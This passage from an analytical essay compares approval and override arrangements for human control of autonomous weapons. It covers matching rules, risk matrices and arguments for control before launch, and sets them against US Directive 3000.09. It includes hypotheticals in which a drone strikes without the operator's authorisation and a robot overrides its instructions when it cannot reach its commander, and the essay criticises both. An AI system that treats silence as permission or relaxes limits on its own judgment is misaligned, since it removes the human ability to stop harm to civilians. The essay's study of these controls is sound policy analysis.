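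Participants valued early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response, and worried about late responses, automation bias, false identifications and dehumanising the target. They disagreed about the 99 per cent figure. Military participants thought it made the system more reliable, while a computer vision expert considered it too uncertain, so operators shown the same figure could differ in how much they trust the system.

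The study supports approval over automatic attack in this scenario, at least among these specialists. It cannot show whether they would have accepted a red-light arrangement, because no option let the aircraft attack unless a human stopped it. The study also did not vary the circumstances, and Verdiesen and Dignum leave the question of whether people would choose different values in a different context to later research.

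## Rules for matching the arrangement to the context

No single arrangement suits every use of an autonomous weapon, because the risks vary with the target, the place and the time available. A matching rule settles most of the choice in advance. Without one, a commander would have to choose an arrangement before each mission, often in a hurry and with a stake in which one was chosen.

### What a matching rule contains

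A matching rule specifies which arrangement a mission requires, based on facts about the mission. For example, a clause might read, "If the target is an incoming missile and the ship is at least 50 kilometres from any air route, a red-light arrangement is enough." A default covers missions that no clause describes. Drafters cannot foresee most weapons or battlefields, so the default may well apply to more missions than the clauses do.

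The rule must also settle conflicts between clauses. If one clause allows an override because the weapon is defending a base, and another requires approval because civilians live nearby, the drafters could let the stricter one prevail. The rule must also depend on facts that a commander can establish before launch. Anyone can check "within two kilometres of a village" on a map, but the commander would have to judge "where the risk to civilians is low" without help from the rule.

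In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark uses "green-light" for an arrangement with a built-in presumption against attacking a target that software has selected or recommended. He argues that this arrangement may be ethically required in some circumstances, while milder control is enough in others. He judges whether control is meaningful by five signs: humans control the critical functions, they can act in time, they do not trust the software too much, they can fairly be blamed for wrongdoing, and the weapon's design secures their control.

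Enemark applies this standard to the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition. Its designers limited where and how long it can fly, but it needs no link to an operator, and apparently nothing makes it call off its attack if people come close to the radar. Enemark concludes that a weapon can have built-in limits and still lack meaningful human control. Schemes for matching the arrangement to the context differ mainly on whether limits set before launch can replace a person who can intervene during the flight.

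### Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules

Amoroso and Tamburrini almost never accept human control during planning as a substitute for control during the attack. They criticise the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats commanders' control during planning as sufficient. That may work for targets whose location planners already know, but not for targets that appear during the mission. They also reject a single strict rule for all weapons, because it could outlaw defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, whose lawfulness had not been disputed.

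Their alternative is a set of if-then rules. The if-part contains three kinds of facts:

- *What* the mission is: whether it is defensive or offensive, whether planners know the targets in advance, and whether the targets are people, crewed vehicles or empty objects.
- *Where* it takes place: above all whether civilians, friendly forces or the enemy's own autonomous systems are present.
- *How* the weapon works: especially whether it loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict.

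The then-part names one of the five levels of control. By default, a human must select the target, either alone (level 1) or from a list that a program suggests (level 2). Level 3, the nearest equivalent of a green-light arrangement, is less strict because the program selects the target and a human approves it, so it needs an exception.

Approval is enough for an attack on a target that planners have already identified, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It is also the minimum for weapons aimed at people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Somebody must still check whether any of the enemy have surrendered or are unable to fight.

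An override is enough only for weapons with exclusively defensive functions. A later version of the proposal narrows this to defence against objects. Loitering, learning and swarming always count in favour of the stricter levels. Full autonomy is unacceptable unless the limits on area and time are so tight that every targeting decision can be traced to a person.

Two uses of missiles show where Amoroso and Tamburrini draw that line. An operator may fire several missiles at a particular group of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. This counts as level 1 because a human has chosen the tanks. The British Brimstone missile can also search for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator marks on a map. Because the missile cannot loiter, the operator must be convinced that the box contains valid targets, but the missile chooses which to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini call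 this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a person select the target by laser, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

A cautious default is needed mainly because nobody can yet predict how these weapons will behave in cluttered, fast-changing places. A force may have to forgo an advantage under an overly strict default until states agree on an exception, but people may die under an overly loose one before states agree on a prohibition. A strict default also requires any state that wants less control to propose and defend an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the chance to negotiate exceptions will win over governments that fear losing their missile defences.

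Because states negotiate slowly, the strict default might leave soldiers without a harmless defence in the meantime. The exceptions also need further drafting. For example, a loitering munition sent against a radar that planners have already mapped qualifies for approval because of its target, but its loitering counts in favour of a stricter level. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer these points as considerations for treaty drafters and do not rank them.

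### Scoring the risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, start from the size of the risk instead of a list of cases. They adapt a framework from the United Nations' climate panel. Assessors consider the hazard (such as the weapon's payload), who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and which responses could limit the damage, such as a geographical boundary in the software or remote shutdown. They then rate how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and look up the result in a matrix. Blanchard and colleagues offer this one as an illustration:

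| Severity of harm | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The assessors also judge how strong their evidence is. A likelihood below 0.2 that rests on weak evidence may deserve the same rating as one between 0.2 and 0.4 that rests on strong evidence. For a serious harm, moving up that one band changes the rating from negligible to high.

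How much risk to tolerate is a separate question, which depends on what a community values. To make the trade-off explicit, Blanchard and colleagues use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *a*) ÷ (*C* × *b*)

*I* is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. *C* is how important the military benefit is in the case at hand. *a* and *b* are the abstract weights of the principle and the benefit. A high *W* favours protecting the principle, so the community should tolerate less risk. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and a benefit of 2 give *W* = 2. Someone who rates the same benefit at 16 gets 0.25 and reaches the opposite conclusion. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers themselves and want a forum of governments, civilians and other affected groups to set the tolerance levels. They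 admit it is hard to say who belongs to the "community" when the rules are international.

This method can lead to prohibition, conditional acceptance or broad acceptance, but it does not cover the choice between approval and override. A force could extend it by first rating the mission under a red-light arrangement. If the risk is too high, the force could rate the mission again under a green-light arrangement, which should make a wrongful attack less likely. If the risk is still too high, neither arrangement is enough.

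This approach has an advantage over fixed categories because it can treat unpredictability as a matter of degree. The Red Cross wants to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a spectrum, and that a very unpredictable weapon with a negligible effect might be acceptable under certain conditions.

### Combining limits and confining autonomy

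SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to develop a scheme for examining human control from legal, ethical and operational perspectives (SIPRI, 2020). It combines three kinds of control: limits on the weapon, control of the environment, and interaction during use. UNIDIR (2022) reports that all three are now widely considered to impose practical limits on autonomous weapons. The ICRC had earlier listed limits on the weapon's task, type of target, surroundings, operating time and movement.

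Under a scheme like this, a planner looks for a combination of controls that is sufficient. A weapon that can attack only radars, for ten minutes, inside a fenced test range, may need little supervision, while one that operates in a city needs a lot. This is close to how armed forces already plan attacks. But without a minimum for each kind of control, a planner could give up human interaction entirely in exchange for a time limit and a boundary, and end up with the Harpy that Enemark criticises.

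*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* proposes a simpler rule that confines autonomy to contexts specified in advance. An armed land robot might operate on open battlefields but not in towns, and its design and its users would both have to keep it within that limit. Some weapons may have no permitted contexts, which amounts to a ban. The proposal responds to the difficulty of verifying meaningful human control, which is far harder to detect than illegal chemicals in a shell. Checking where a robot operated is comparatively easy. However, the rule does not determine which arrangement the robot needs within its permitted contexts.

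Miller argues that a force should use a green-light weapon wherever it is fit for purpose, and a red-light weapon only in combat conditions where nothing else would work. In one form he accepts, the weapon pauses before attacking, and its supervisors have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable judgment about whether to override it.

### Six uses compared

The works that propose these schemes do not address all six uses in the table, so the entries apply their principles to new cases. The entries for the risk matrix assume that a negligible or low risk permits a red-light arrangement and a high risk requires a green-light arrangement.

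| Use | If-then rules | Risk matrix | Combined limits | Permitted contexts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship under missile attack | Red light | Red light | Red light, with tight limits on targets | Red light, if the open sea is on the list | Agreement |
| Radar in an empty desert | Green light or stricter | Red light | Red light, for a short mission | Red light | Disagreement |
| Vehicle in a town | Human selects the target | Red or green light, depending on the evidence | Green light | No autonomy | Disagreement |
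| Soldiers in open country | Green light if no civilians are present, otherwise human selects | Green light | Human selects the target | Red light possible | Disagreement |
| Armed border sentry | Green light | Green light | Human selects the target | Red light possible in a closed zone | Disagreement |
| Drones with a jammed link | No attack | Depends on the place | No attack, except within very tight limits | Depends on the place | Neither arrangement works |

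The schemes assign the ship the same arrangement, a red light, because the target is an object, the sea is fairly empty and waiting may kill the crew. But Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that a mass attack may require a response faster than any human reaction. They suggest a display that colours incoming objects by their similarity to known projectiles. This would help a crew with 60 seconds, but hardly one with 10. Against the fastest missiles, the crew would have no real chance to use the red light, so safety depends on what they have programmed the weapon to ignore.

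If the planners have mapped a fixed radar and the desert around it is empty, an attack without approval is unlikely to hurt a civilian. The if-then rules still require approval. The delay does little harm, because the radar will still be there in ten minutes, and the check protects a herder who has stopped beside the radar. Requiring approval is a bigger problem if the weapon must fly beyond radio range. A red-light arrangement would not work there either, so the alternative would be an off-the-loop attack within tight limits.

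Suppose an armed vehicle operates in a town and 5 per cent of its software's target nominations are wrong. A wrong attack would cause major harm, but its likelihood is below 0.2, so the matrix rates the risk as low and permits a red-light arrangement. If the 5 per cent figure comes from tests on country roads, the assessors should treat the evidence as weak, which raises the rating to high. The rating therefore depends on whether somebody questions the evidence. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default does not, and it is more convincing where one mistake can kill a family.

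The widest disagreement is over attacks on soldiers in open country. The permitted-contexts proposal would allow armed robots on an open battlefield, while the ICRC's ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons against people anywhere, with or without civilians nearby. A green-light arrangement with a separate approval for the attack is a reasonable compromise, since an operator can see soldiers raising their hands in surrender. It will not satisfy those who think a person must also have found and chosen the victim.

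**The border sentry.** Amoroso and Tamburrini place a South Korean sentry robot under their approval rule, even though a gun that guards a frontier could count as "exclusively defensive" and an override might therefore seem enough. Time pressure does not justify an override either, because a person on foot whom the sentry detects a kilometre away needs about 12 minutes to reach it, which is long enough for a guard to look, issue a warning and decide. On a peaceful border the task is closer to policing, and Miller considers autonomous weapons unacceptable for law enforcement in peacetime.

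**The jammed drones.** According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working mechanism for doing so. Jamming removes the mechanism and usually the awareness. The operator can then neither approve nor override an attack, so red-light drones need a safeguard that makes them hold their fire. Partial jamming is also dangerous when drones operate in a group. If each of ten drones independently has a 90 per cent chance of receiving a stop command, the chance that all ten receive it is only 35 per cent (0.9^10). A force that wants its drones to attack despite jamming wants an off-the-loop weapon and should have to justify it as one.

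### Changing the arrangement during a mission

A mission can move from one row of the table to another, as when a vehicle drives from open country into a town or a quiet patrol at sea comes under attack. The force therefore needs triggers for changing the arrangement, and these should be events that the weapon or its crew can detect. Reasons to move from override to approval include a target approaching houses, an unexpected civilian aircraft and a run of nominations that the operator has had to reject. A failing radio link is a reason to stop attacks altogether, because both approval and override depend on it.

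The case for switching from a green-light to a red-light arrangement is strongest when the operator can't approve targets fast enough. In the earlier example, an operator with 60 seconds had time to check six slow objects. If a seventh appears, at least one will go unopposed if the ship has to wait for approval. A red-light arrangement lets the ship fire at all seven, but the operator still doesn't have time to check the seventh.

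Switching to the stricter mode is harder once events speed up. Suppose six objects approach the ship while its defences are in automatic mode and holding fire until the last safe moment. After 20 seconds the captain suspects that one of them is an airliner and switches to manual. The operator needs 10 seconds to judge each object and has 40 seconds left, enough for only four, so two reach the ship unopposed. Few captains would accept that. A better design lets the crew withhold fire from the doubtful object and leave the other five in automatic mode.

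The operator may also have lost track of events while supervising. Miller adds that a red-light weapon may perform much worse under human control than under machine control, although machine control may be more dangerous to civilians. The Lieber Institute post recommends a command path for human intervention, but that path will be of little use if the operator first sees the battle after taking over.

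Some weapons may switch arrangements without anyone deciding that they should. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes a hypothetical drone that predicts a vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and asks its operators to authorise a strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone attacks and kills six noncombatants. The request looked like a green-light prompt, but the drone attacked without receiving an answer, so it was in a red-light arrangement by then. The vehicle's approach to a residential area should have made the controls stricter, but instead it set a deadline for firing. If the operator hasn't authorised a strike by the deadline, the drone should cancel it.

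Enemark objects to making it too easy to change modes. If a person can hand a critical function to the machine by flicking a switch, the design encourages people to do so under pressure and weakens their control. One answer is to let the weapon move to the stricter mode automatically, but require a named commander's order, which is recorded, to return it to the milder one. This suits a drone hunting trucks better than a ship's defences, because an enemy who learned what triggers the stricter mode, such as a civilian transponder signal, could use it to delay the ship's fire.

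### Objections to matching rules

Commanders may classify missions in their own favour, because the word "defensive" can cover so many of them. A drone that attacks an ambush is defending a convoy, and almost any offensive includes bases that need protection. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states agree on the exceptions together and notify one another when they rely on them. They also cite a proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement and show them to a treaty organisation when there is enough evidence of illegal use. Records deter abuse only if states join the treaty and hand them over, and they are examined only after people have been harmed. Rules based on location or type of target are harder to interpret favourably than rules based on a mission's purpose. But armed forces sometimes demand more human control than their weapons require, as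 the change to the Brimstone shows.

A second worry is that contexts change faster than rules. Drafters can partly address this by applying the rule to every place the target could reach during the mission. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 5 kilometres from a town, can reach it in 6 minutes, so a drone that will hunt the truck for longer than that should follow the rule for towns from the start. But in two hours the same truck could cover 100 kilometres, and in most inhabited countries that range includes a town. This approach would therefore largely limit milder arrangements to short missions, remote places and targets that cannot move. That is a real restriction, but it applies to the missions whose outcomes commanders can least foresee.

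The objection that thresholds are arbitrary is strongest against the risk matrix. It rates a serious harm as a negligible risk at a likelihood of 0.19 but as a high risk at 0.21. It also puts likelihoods of one in a thousand and one in six in the same column, which is far too coarse for a weapon that may attack many times. The matrix does not specify whether the likelihood is for one attack or a whole mission. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of error, the risk of a major harm is rated low for a single attack. Over twelve independent attacks, as in the example of the column of trucks, the chance of at least one error is 46 per cent and the risk is rated high.

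Blanchard and colleagues accept that subjective ratings could lead regulators to judge similar weapons differently, and that developers and operators might then doubt the rules. They suggest stating the quality of the evidence openly, and discuss replacing fixed categories with continuous scales that show ranges of uncertainty. These changes would remove the sudden jumps between categories, but regulators would still have to draw a line somewhere. Speed limits are also arbitrary, yet drivers can follow them. If-then rules still need thresholds, even if they don't use numbers. For example, a rule for places "where civilians are not present" requires someone to decide how certain the force must be and how recently it must have checked. If the drafters don't specify this, the commander will decide.

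## Arguments that approval and override are unnecessary or insufficient

Most rules for choosing between approval and override assume that a person should be able to affect an attack while the weapon is operating. Some writers think people can exercise all the necessary control before launch, which would make both arrangements unnecessary. Others think neither arrangement is enough for some targets, especially people.

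### Completing control before launch

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can have meaningful control over off-the-loop weapons. In his view, requiring people to control each attack as it happens would be a disguised ban. Armies would have to give up missile defences that fire faster than anyone can react. They might also lose shells that scatter several warheads, because nobody can foresee exactly what will be under each one when it falls.

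Wood then distinguishes control over a weapon from control over its results. He describes a thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels. If the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, even if a visiting colleague, about whom it has no information, will fall ill in the cold. Wood holds that the owner still controls the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting the visitor. Similarly, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade without controlling every fragment.

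On this view, people control a weapon through the decisions they make before using it. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Within such physical limits, the planner chooses where and when the weapon operates and specifies what counts as a target. The planner might require radar, sound and vibration sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that identify things the weapon must never attack. These restrictions rule out some outcomes, and if the planner understands the weapon well enough to foresee the rest, its actions still reflect the planner's intentions. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop.

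People can also offload their will to a machine by letting it decide for them. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. Someone who sees the recommendation before forming a view, and trusts the software more than their own judgment, may approve every strike without really deciding anything. Wood accepts that design and training can reduce this danger. But his argument implies that a green-light arrangement can involve less human control than an off-the-loop weapon whose user had to think through the whole mission.

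Operators who rush an approval are plausibly offloading the decision to the machine. However, whether people offload a decision or use the machine to extend their own will depends on how they decide, and they can decide badly at any stage. A planner who accepts the manufacturer's default target list offloads as much as an operator who clicks "approve" without looking. An operator who approves a drone's nomination of a particular launcher they were already searching for is extending their own will.

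### When the scene changes after launch

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. He would let a planner use it at night, when tanks may be in the fields but farmers and builders are probably at home. Suppose a planner sends it over farmland from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. At 3 a.m. a river bursts its banks, villagers drive out in bulldozers to repair the damage, and the weapon kills one of the drivers.

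By Wood's reasoning, the planner had control throughout, because they knew the weapon could make this mistake and accepted the risk, as the soldier with the grenade does. But a grenade explodes within seconds, while the planner may hear about the flood before the weapon finds the bulldozer and be unable to stop the attack. The planner might also have been able to choose a weapon with a radio link, an option the soldier did not have. The First Additional Protocol requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A planner who gives up the ability to do so needs a reason, such as distance or jamming, and Wood's account of control does not provide one.

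Wood's standard for meaningful control is also low. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is grossly negligent. If control is compatible with gross negligence, it gives little protection to people nearby. Wood accepts that other legal and ethical principles may forbid the use of a weapon that is under control. His argument therefore answers one objection to off-the-loop weapons but does not show that using them is permissible.

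Wood's argument for the value of the limits themselves is stronger. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any ten minutes that a bulldozer enters the area and the weapon attacks it. Over two hours, the chance of at least one such attack is about 11 per cent (1 − 0.99^12). A supervisor who could stop four out of five such attacks would reduce it to just over 2 per cent. Cutting the mission to ten minutes would reduce it to 1 per cent without a supervisor, although the weapon might not find the tanks in that time.

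If Wood is right, a force can do without approval and override whenever its limits leave little room for surprises. He assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not learn in the field. Evidence that planners often mispredict what will enter an area, or that supervisors often stop attacks for unforeseen reasons, would count against him. American officials have had such doubts about a small munition that could search for ground vehicles by itself. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary quoted in Deveraux's U.S. Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), says that the munition passed its tests but that the Pentagon never fielded it. Leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search area or the mission time grew.

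### Written directives and delegated intent

Devitt proposes recording the decisions made before launch in an "advance control directive". The commander first works through possible events in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down events that are too fast for people to follow and speeding up long patrols on which little happens. The commander then signs the directive, which specifies the permitted missions and conditions, the risks the commander accepts, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the weapon must keep.

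Devitt models her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. She admits there is ample evidence that these documents fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly and unpredictably. She replies that designers can limit what a machine does, and that a machine will not depart from what the commander authorised. This addresses disobedience, but care directives often fail because patients did not foresee their circumstances, and a weapon that cannot depart from an outdated plan makes that problem worse. Another difference is that patients make decisions about their own lives. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal liability and moral injury, but civilians near the target face a greater risk and have not consented to it.

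A directive could work alongside approval and override by specifying, for each foreseeable situation, whether the weapon needs approval, may proceed unless someone stops it, or must hold fire. It would replace the operator only where events are too fast or slow for a person to follow, or where the weapon is out of contact. Exercises could test the directive with surprises its drafters had not been told about. If it failed to cover many of them, a force should not rely on it alone.

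Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" for a looser idea. They start from mission command, a military practice in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They want commanders to treat autonomous machines similarly, because constant supervision reduces speed and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

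In one fictional example, a robot vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to report back with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The robot's message does not get through, so the robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the detour once it is under way.

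Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which is reasonable when delay could kill the patient. The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. Suppose a drone must get its commander's approval before attacking within 500 metres of a village. If it cannot reach the commander and attacks anyway because it calculates that this serves the mission, later approval cannot undo any harm to the villagers. Wood's argument depends on limits that stay fixed, whereas this version of human command lets a machine relax a limit to serve the purpose behind it, so a force cannot apply both to the same limit.

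If a force applied the idea to attacks, a machine could choose to treat an unanswered request as permission. That is less protective than a red-light arrangement with a working override. Tests in which machines repeatedly interpreted orders differently from their commanders would count against the proposal. The evacuation story illustrates the idea but does not show that it works.

### Judgement across the engagement

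Deveraux also thinks the debate concentrates too much on the last moments of a strike. He argues that a human is always in the loop if one counts the people who design the weapon, give it a mission and decide to launch it. He wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement through four requirements:

- **Certification:** planners and operators have trained and qualified on the weapon.
- **Authority:** the rules state which commanders may release it.
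- **Restrictions:** the plan sets such things as the attack area and the longest time the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability:** the force investigates unintended attacks and shares the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation mishaps.

Deveraux thinks that if a trained staff plans a lawful attack in this way, their judgement is sufficient for launch and no later approval is needed. He also doubts that the override on defensive systems adds much, given how fast they operate and the danger of automation bias.

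These requirements would also improve a green-light weapon, but Deveraux's scenarios show why they are a weak substitute for approval. In one, drones watch an enemy supply route and may attack if they detect three or more vehicles together. Refugees and aid workers also travel in convoys, so the rule is safe only if the planners know that no civilians will use the road. Deveraux expects that some strikes could happen without anyone knowing, which undermines his fourth requirement because people can't investigate mistakes they haven't noticed.

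He also wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control, but a standard that every weapon meets cannot help a force choose between approval and override. The four requirements are easier to test. If units that met them made many more wrongful attacks than units that also required approval, planning alone would not be enough.

### Certifying the weapon

In Technology and Society, Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. Because she distrusts decisions made at the last second, she would have a senior official certify that the target is legitimate under stated conditions. She would then require the weapon's makers and the force that buys it to prove that it identifies targets and responds to unexpected events better than people would in similar circumstances.

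Cummings argues that a Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building meets this standard. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets fell far short of it, and that engineers did not know how to test them for errors. She also wanted to end American arms manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She believes that if a weapon proved better than people, forces would have a duty to use it.

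Her assessment of the technology is seven years old, but reliability is still hard to prove. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials must also take place in conditions similar to those in which the force will use the weapon.

Even then, certification would not show whether the force should drop approval or override. For that, the force needs to compare the weapon alone with the same weapon and an operator, not with a person working alone. The result would support Cummings if operators added more errors than they caught, but certification would not justify removing them if the reverse were true.

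### Comparing machines with real soldiers

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised human soldier who sees the situation accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended. Real soldiers have biases, and fear and exhaustion worsen their judgement. Cummings's account of the American helicopters shot down over Iraq in 1994 supports his argument, because one government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the disaster.

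Heller's criticism also applies to the operator of a green-light or red-light weapon. If the operator is as fallible as the F-15 pilots were, requiring their approval may achieve little. His argument therefore favours less human involvement wherever operators do not improve on the software. The argument would be weaker if there were evidence that ordinary operators, under realistic pressure, prevent many more wrongful attacks than they cause.

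Critics can accept everything Heller claims about soldiers and still object. If soldiers would make ten wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements and a machine would make four, preventing six wrongful attacks would be a strong reason to use the machine. But it would still be unresolved who must answer for the machine's four wrongful attacks, and whether a machine may decide to kill at all.

Having a person decide does not guarantee that anyone will be punished either. After the helicopter shootdown, a court-martial tried one officer, a member of the radar plane's crew, and acquitted him. But investigators could at least ask the pilots what they had seen and why they fired. A green-light arrangement keeps such questioning possible because a person approves each attack. Whether that is worth six more wrongful attacks is a value judgment.

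### Targets for which no button is enough

Some opponents of autonomous attacks on people argue that approval and override both come too late. By the time the system nominates a target, its software has already sorted the people in view into targets and non-targets, using a description somebody wrote earlier. The operator may examine only the people the software has picked out.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They think autonomous weapons will fail this test. Wood replies that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, and that people control thermostats even though thermostats cannot do so. This reply is persuasive for artillery shells, but a weapon that searches for people takes over a task in which soldiers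 must respond to reasons, such as someone having raised both hands.

Another, more practical objection is that machines may be unable to identify legitimate targets. Deveraux cites Leonard Kahn, who claims that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a machine that could recognise combatants might be unable to identify which of them are legitimate targets, because that depends on context, often political. Deveraux answers that programmers could use typical signs of a fighter: being armed, wearing the enemy's uniform and being on enemy-held ground. But a badly wounded soldier still holding a rifle, whom the law protects, may show all three signs. Sparrow accepts that surrender is easier to recognise in some other kinds of warfare and rarely arises in some roles, so this objection does not support a ban on every autonomous weapon.

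Human Rights Watch has argued that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful human control, while the Red Cross wants to prohibit those that target people. Either ban would rule out red-light attacks on people. A green-light attack might remain lawful if a person really chose the target. But if changing a setting would let a drone attack without approval, a ban on that capability would cover the drone even if its operators always required approval. A stricter ban on letting software nominate people as targets would also cover decision aids such as Lavender, which are not weapons.

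Realistic trials could undermine the practical objection by showing that software reliably recognises surrender and injury. They would not affect the moral objection that killing people because they match a description violates their dignity. However, people who hold that view have to accept that a ban may lead to the deaths of some people whom an autonomous weapon could have protected.

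## What states and international bodies require

No treaty in force requires a human to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks or to be able to stop them. The laws of war apply to these weapons and require armed forces to spare civilians and take precautions, but they do not specify what an operator must do. The United States has published an unusually detailed national policy on the subject.

### The American directive

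The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not generally require a person to approve individual attacks. Because the directive's wording covers commanders as well as operators, a commander may supply the judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon.

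The directive does not clearly require an override for each attack either. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither provision sets a time limit for switching a weapon off, so a drone that takes a minute to switch off could arguably comply even if it strikes 26 seconds after nominating a target. Only the definition of an operator-supervised weapon includes a timing condition.

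Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not use that phrase, and it includes a process for approving weapons that attack without further human input. The claim is true only if "the loop" includes the people who launch the weapon, which is the broad sense Deveraux prefers.

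### Senior officials approve the weapon, not the attack

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

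The reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also verify that tests were realistic, that operators can understand the interface, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The reviewers' permission covers only the kind of use they considered. The weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original permission. A drone approved for hunting rocket launchers in a desert would probably need a new review before it hunted them in towns. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a weapon must also be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning.

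A force cannot avoid the review by fielding a drone in a green-light mode and changing the setting later, because the review covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Regional commanders also need permission to modify a weapon to operate outside the exemptions. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Developers may have avoided the review because the reviewers were so demanding, or the armed forces may have built exempt weapons instead.

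### The exemption for fast or massed attacks

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode and some red-light weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, are exempt from the review. The exemption for red-light weapons has four conditions, each corresponding to the control arrangement or to a contextual factor.

| Condition | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
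| An operator supervises the weapon and can end an engagement | Red-light arrangement |
| The targets are materiel, meaning military equipment | Type of target |
| The weapon provides local defence for a place or platform with people in it | Defence, with lives at risk |
| The attack is time-critical, or large enough to saturate the defences | Time pressure |

The exemption is therefore a matching rule, like the if-then rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose. If all four conditions hold, a force may use a red-light arrangement without special permission. If any condition fails, the weapon goes to the three officials, who may permit a red-light arrangement or even an off-the-loop system. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a human would choose the target instead.

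The conditions don't mention civilians, so a missile battery next to a busy air route can qualify as easily as a ship in an empty ocean. "Materiel" can include crewed equipment, such as a fighter aircraft. The exemption depends on how the force intends to use the weapon, not on what the weapon hits. A battery meant to intercept missiles would still qualify if its computer could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery's did in 2003.

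The directive separately exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, even if the attack is neither time-critical nor massed. The need to protect people does not easily justify this exemption, because no one is on board to be killed while the weapons wait for approval. Nor does the fact that a distant operator may be slow to approve a shot, since that operator would also be slow to stop one.

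The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming a drone's electronics. This exemption does not require an operator to supervise the weapon.

### Attempts to revise the American rules

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No new version appears to have become public by late November, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy. The memorandum also orders an annual review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

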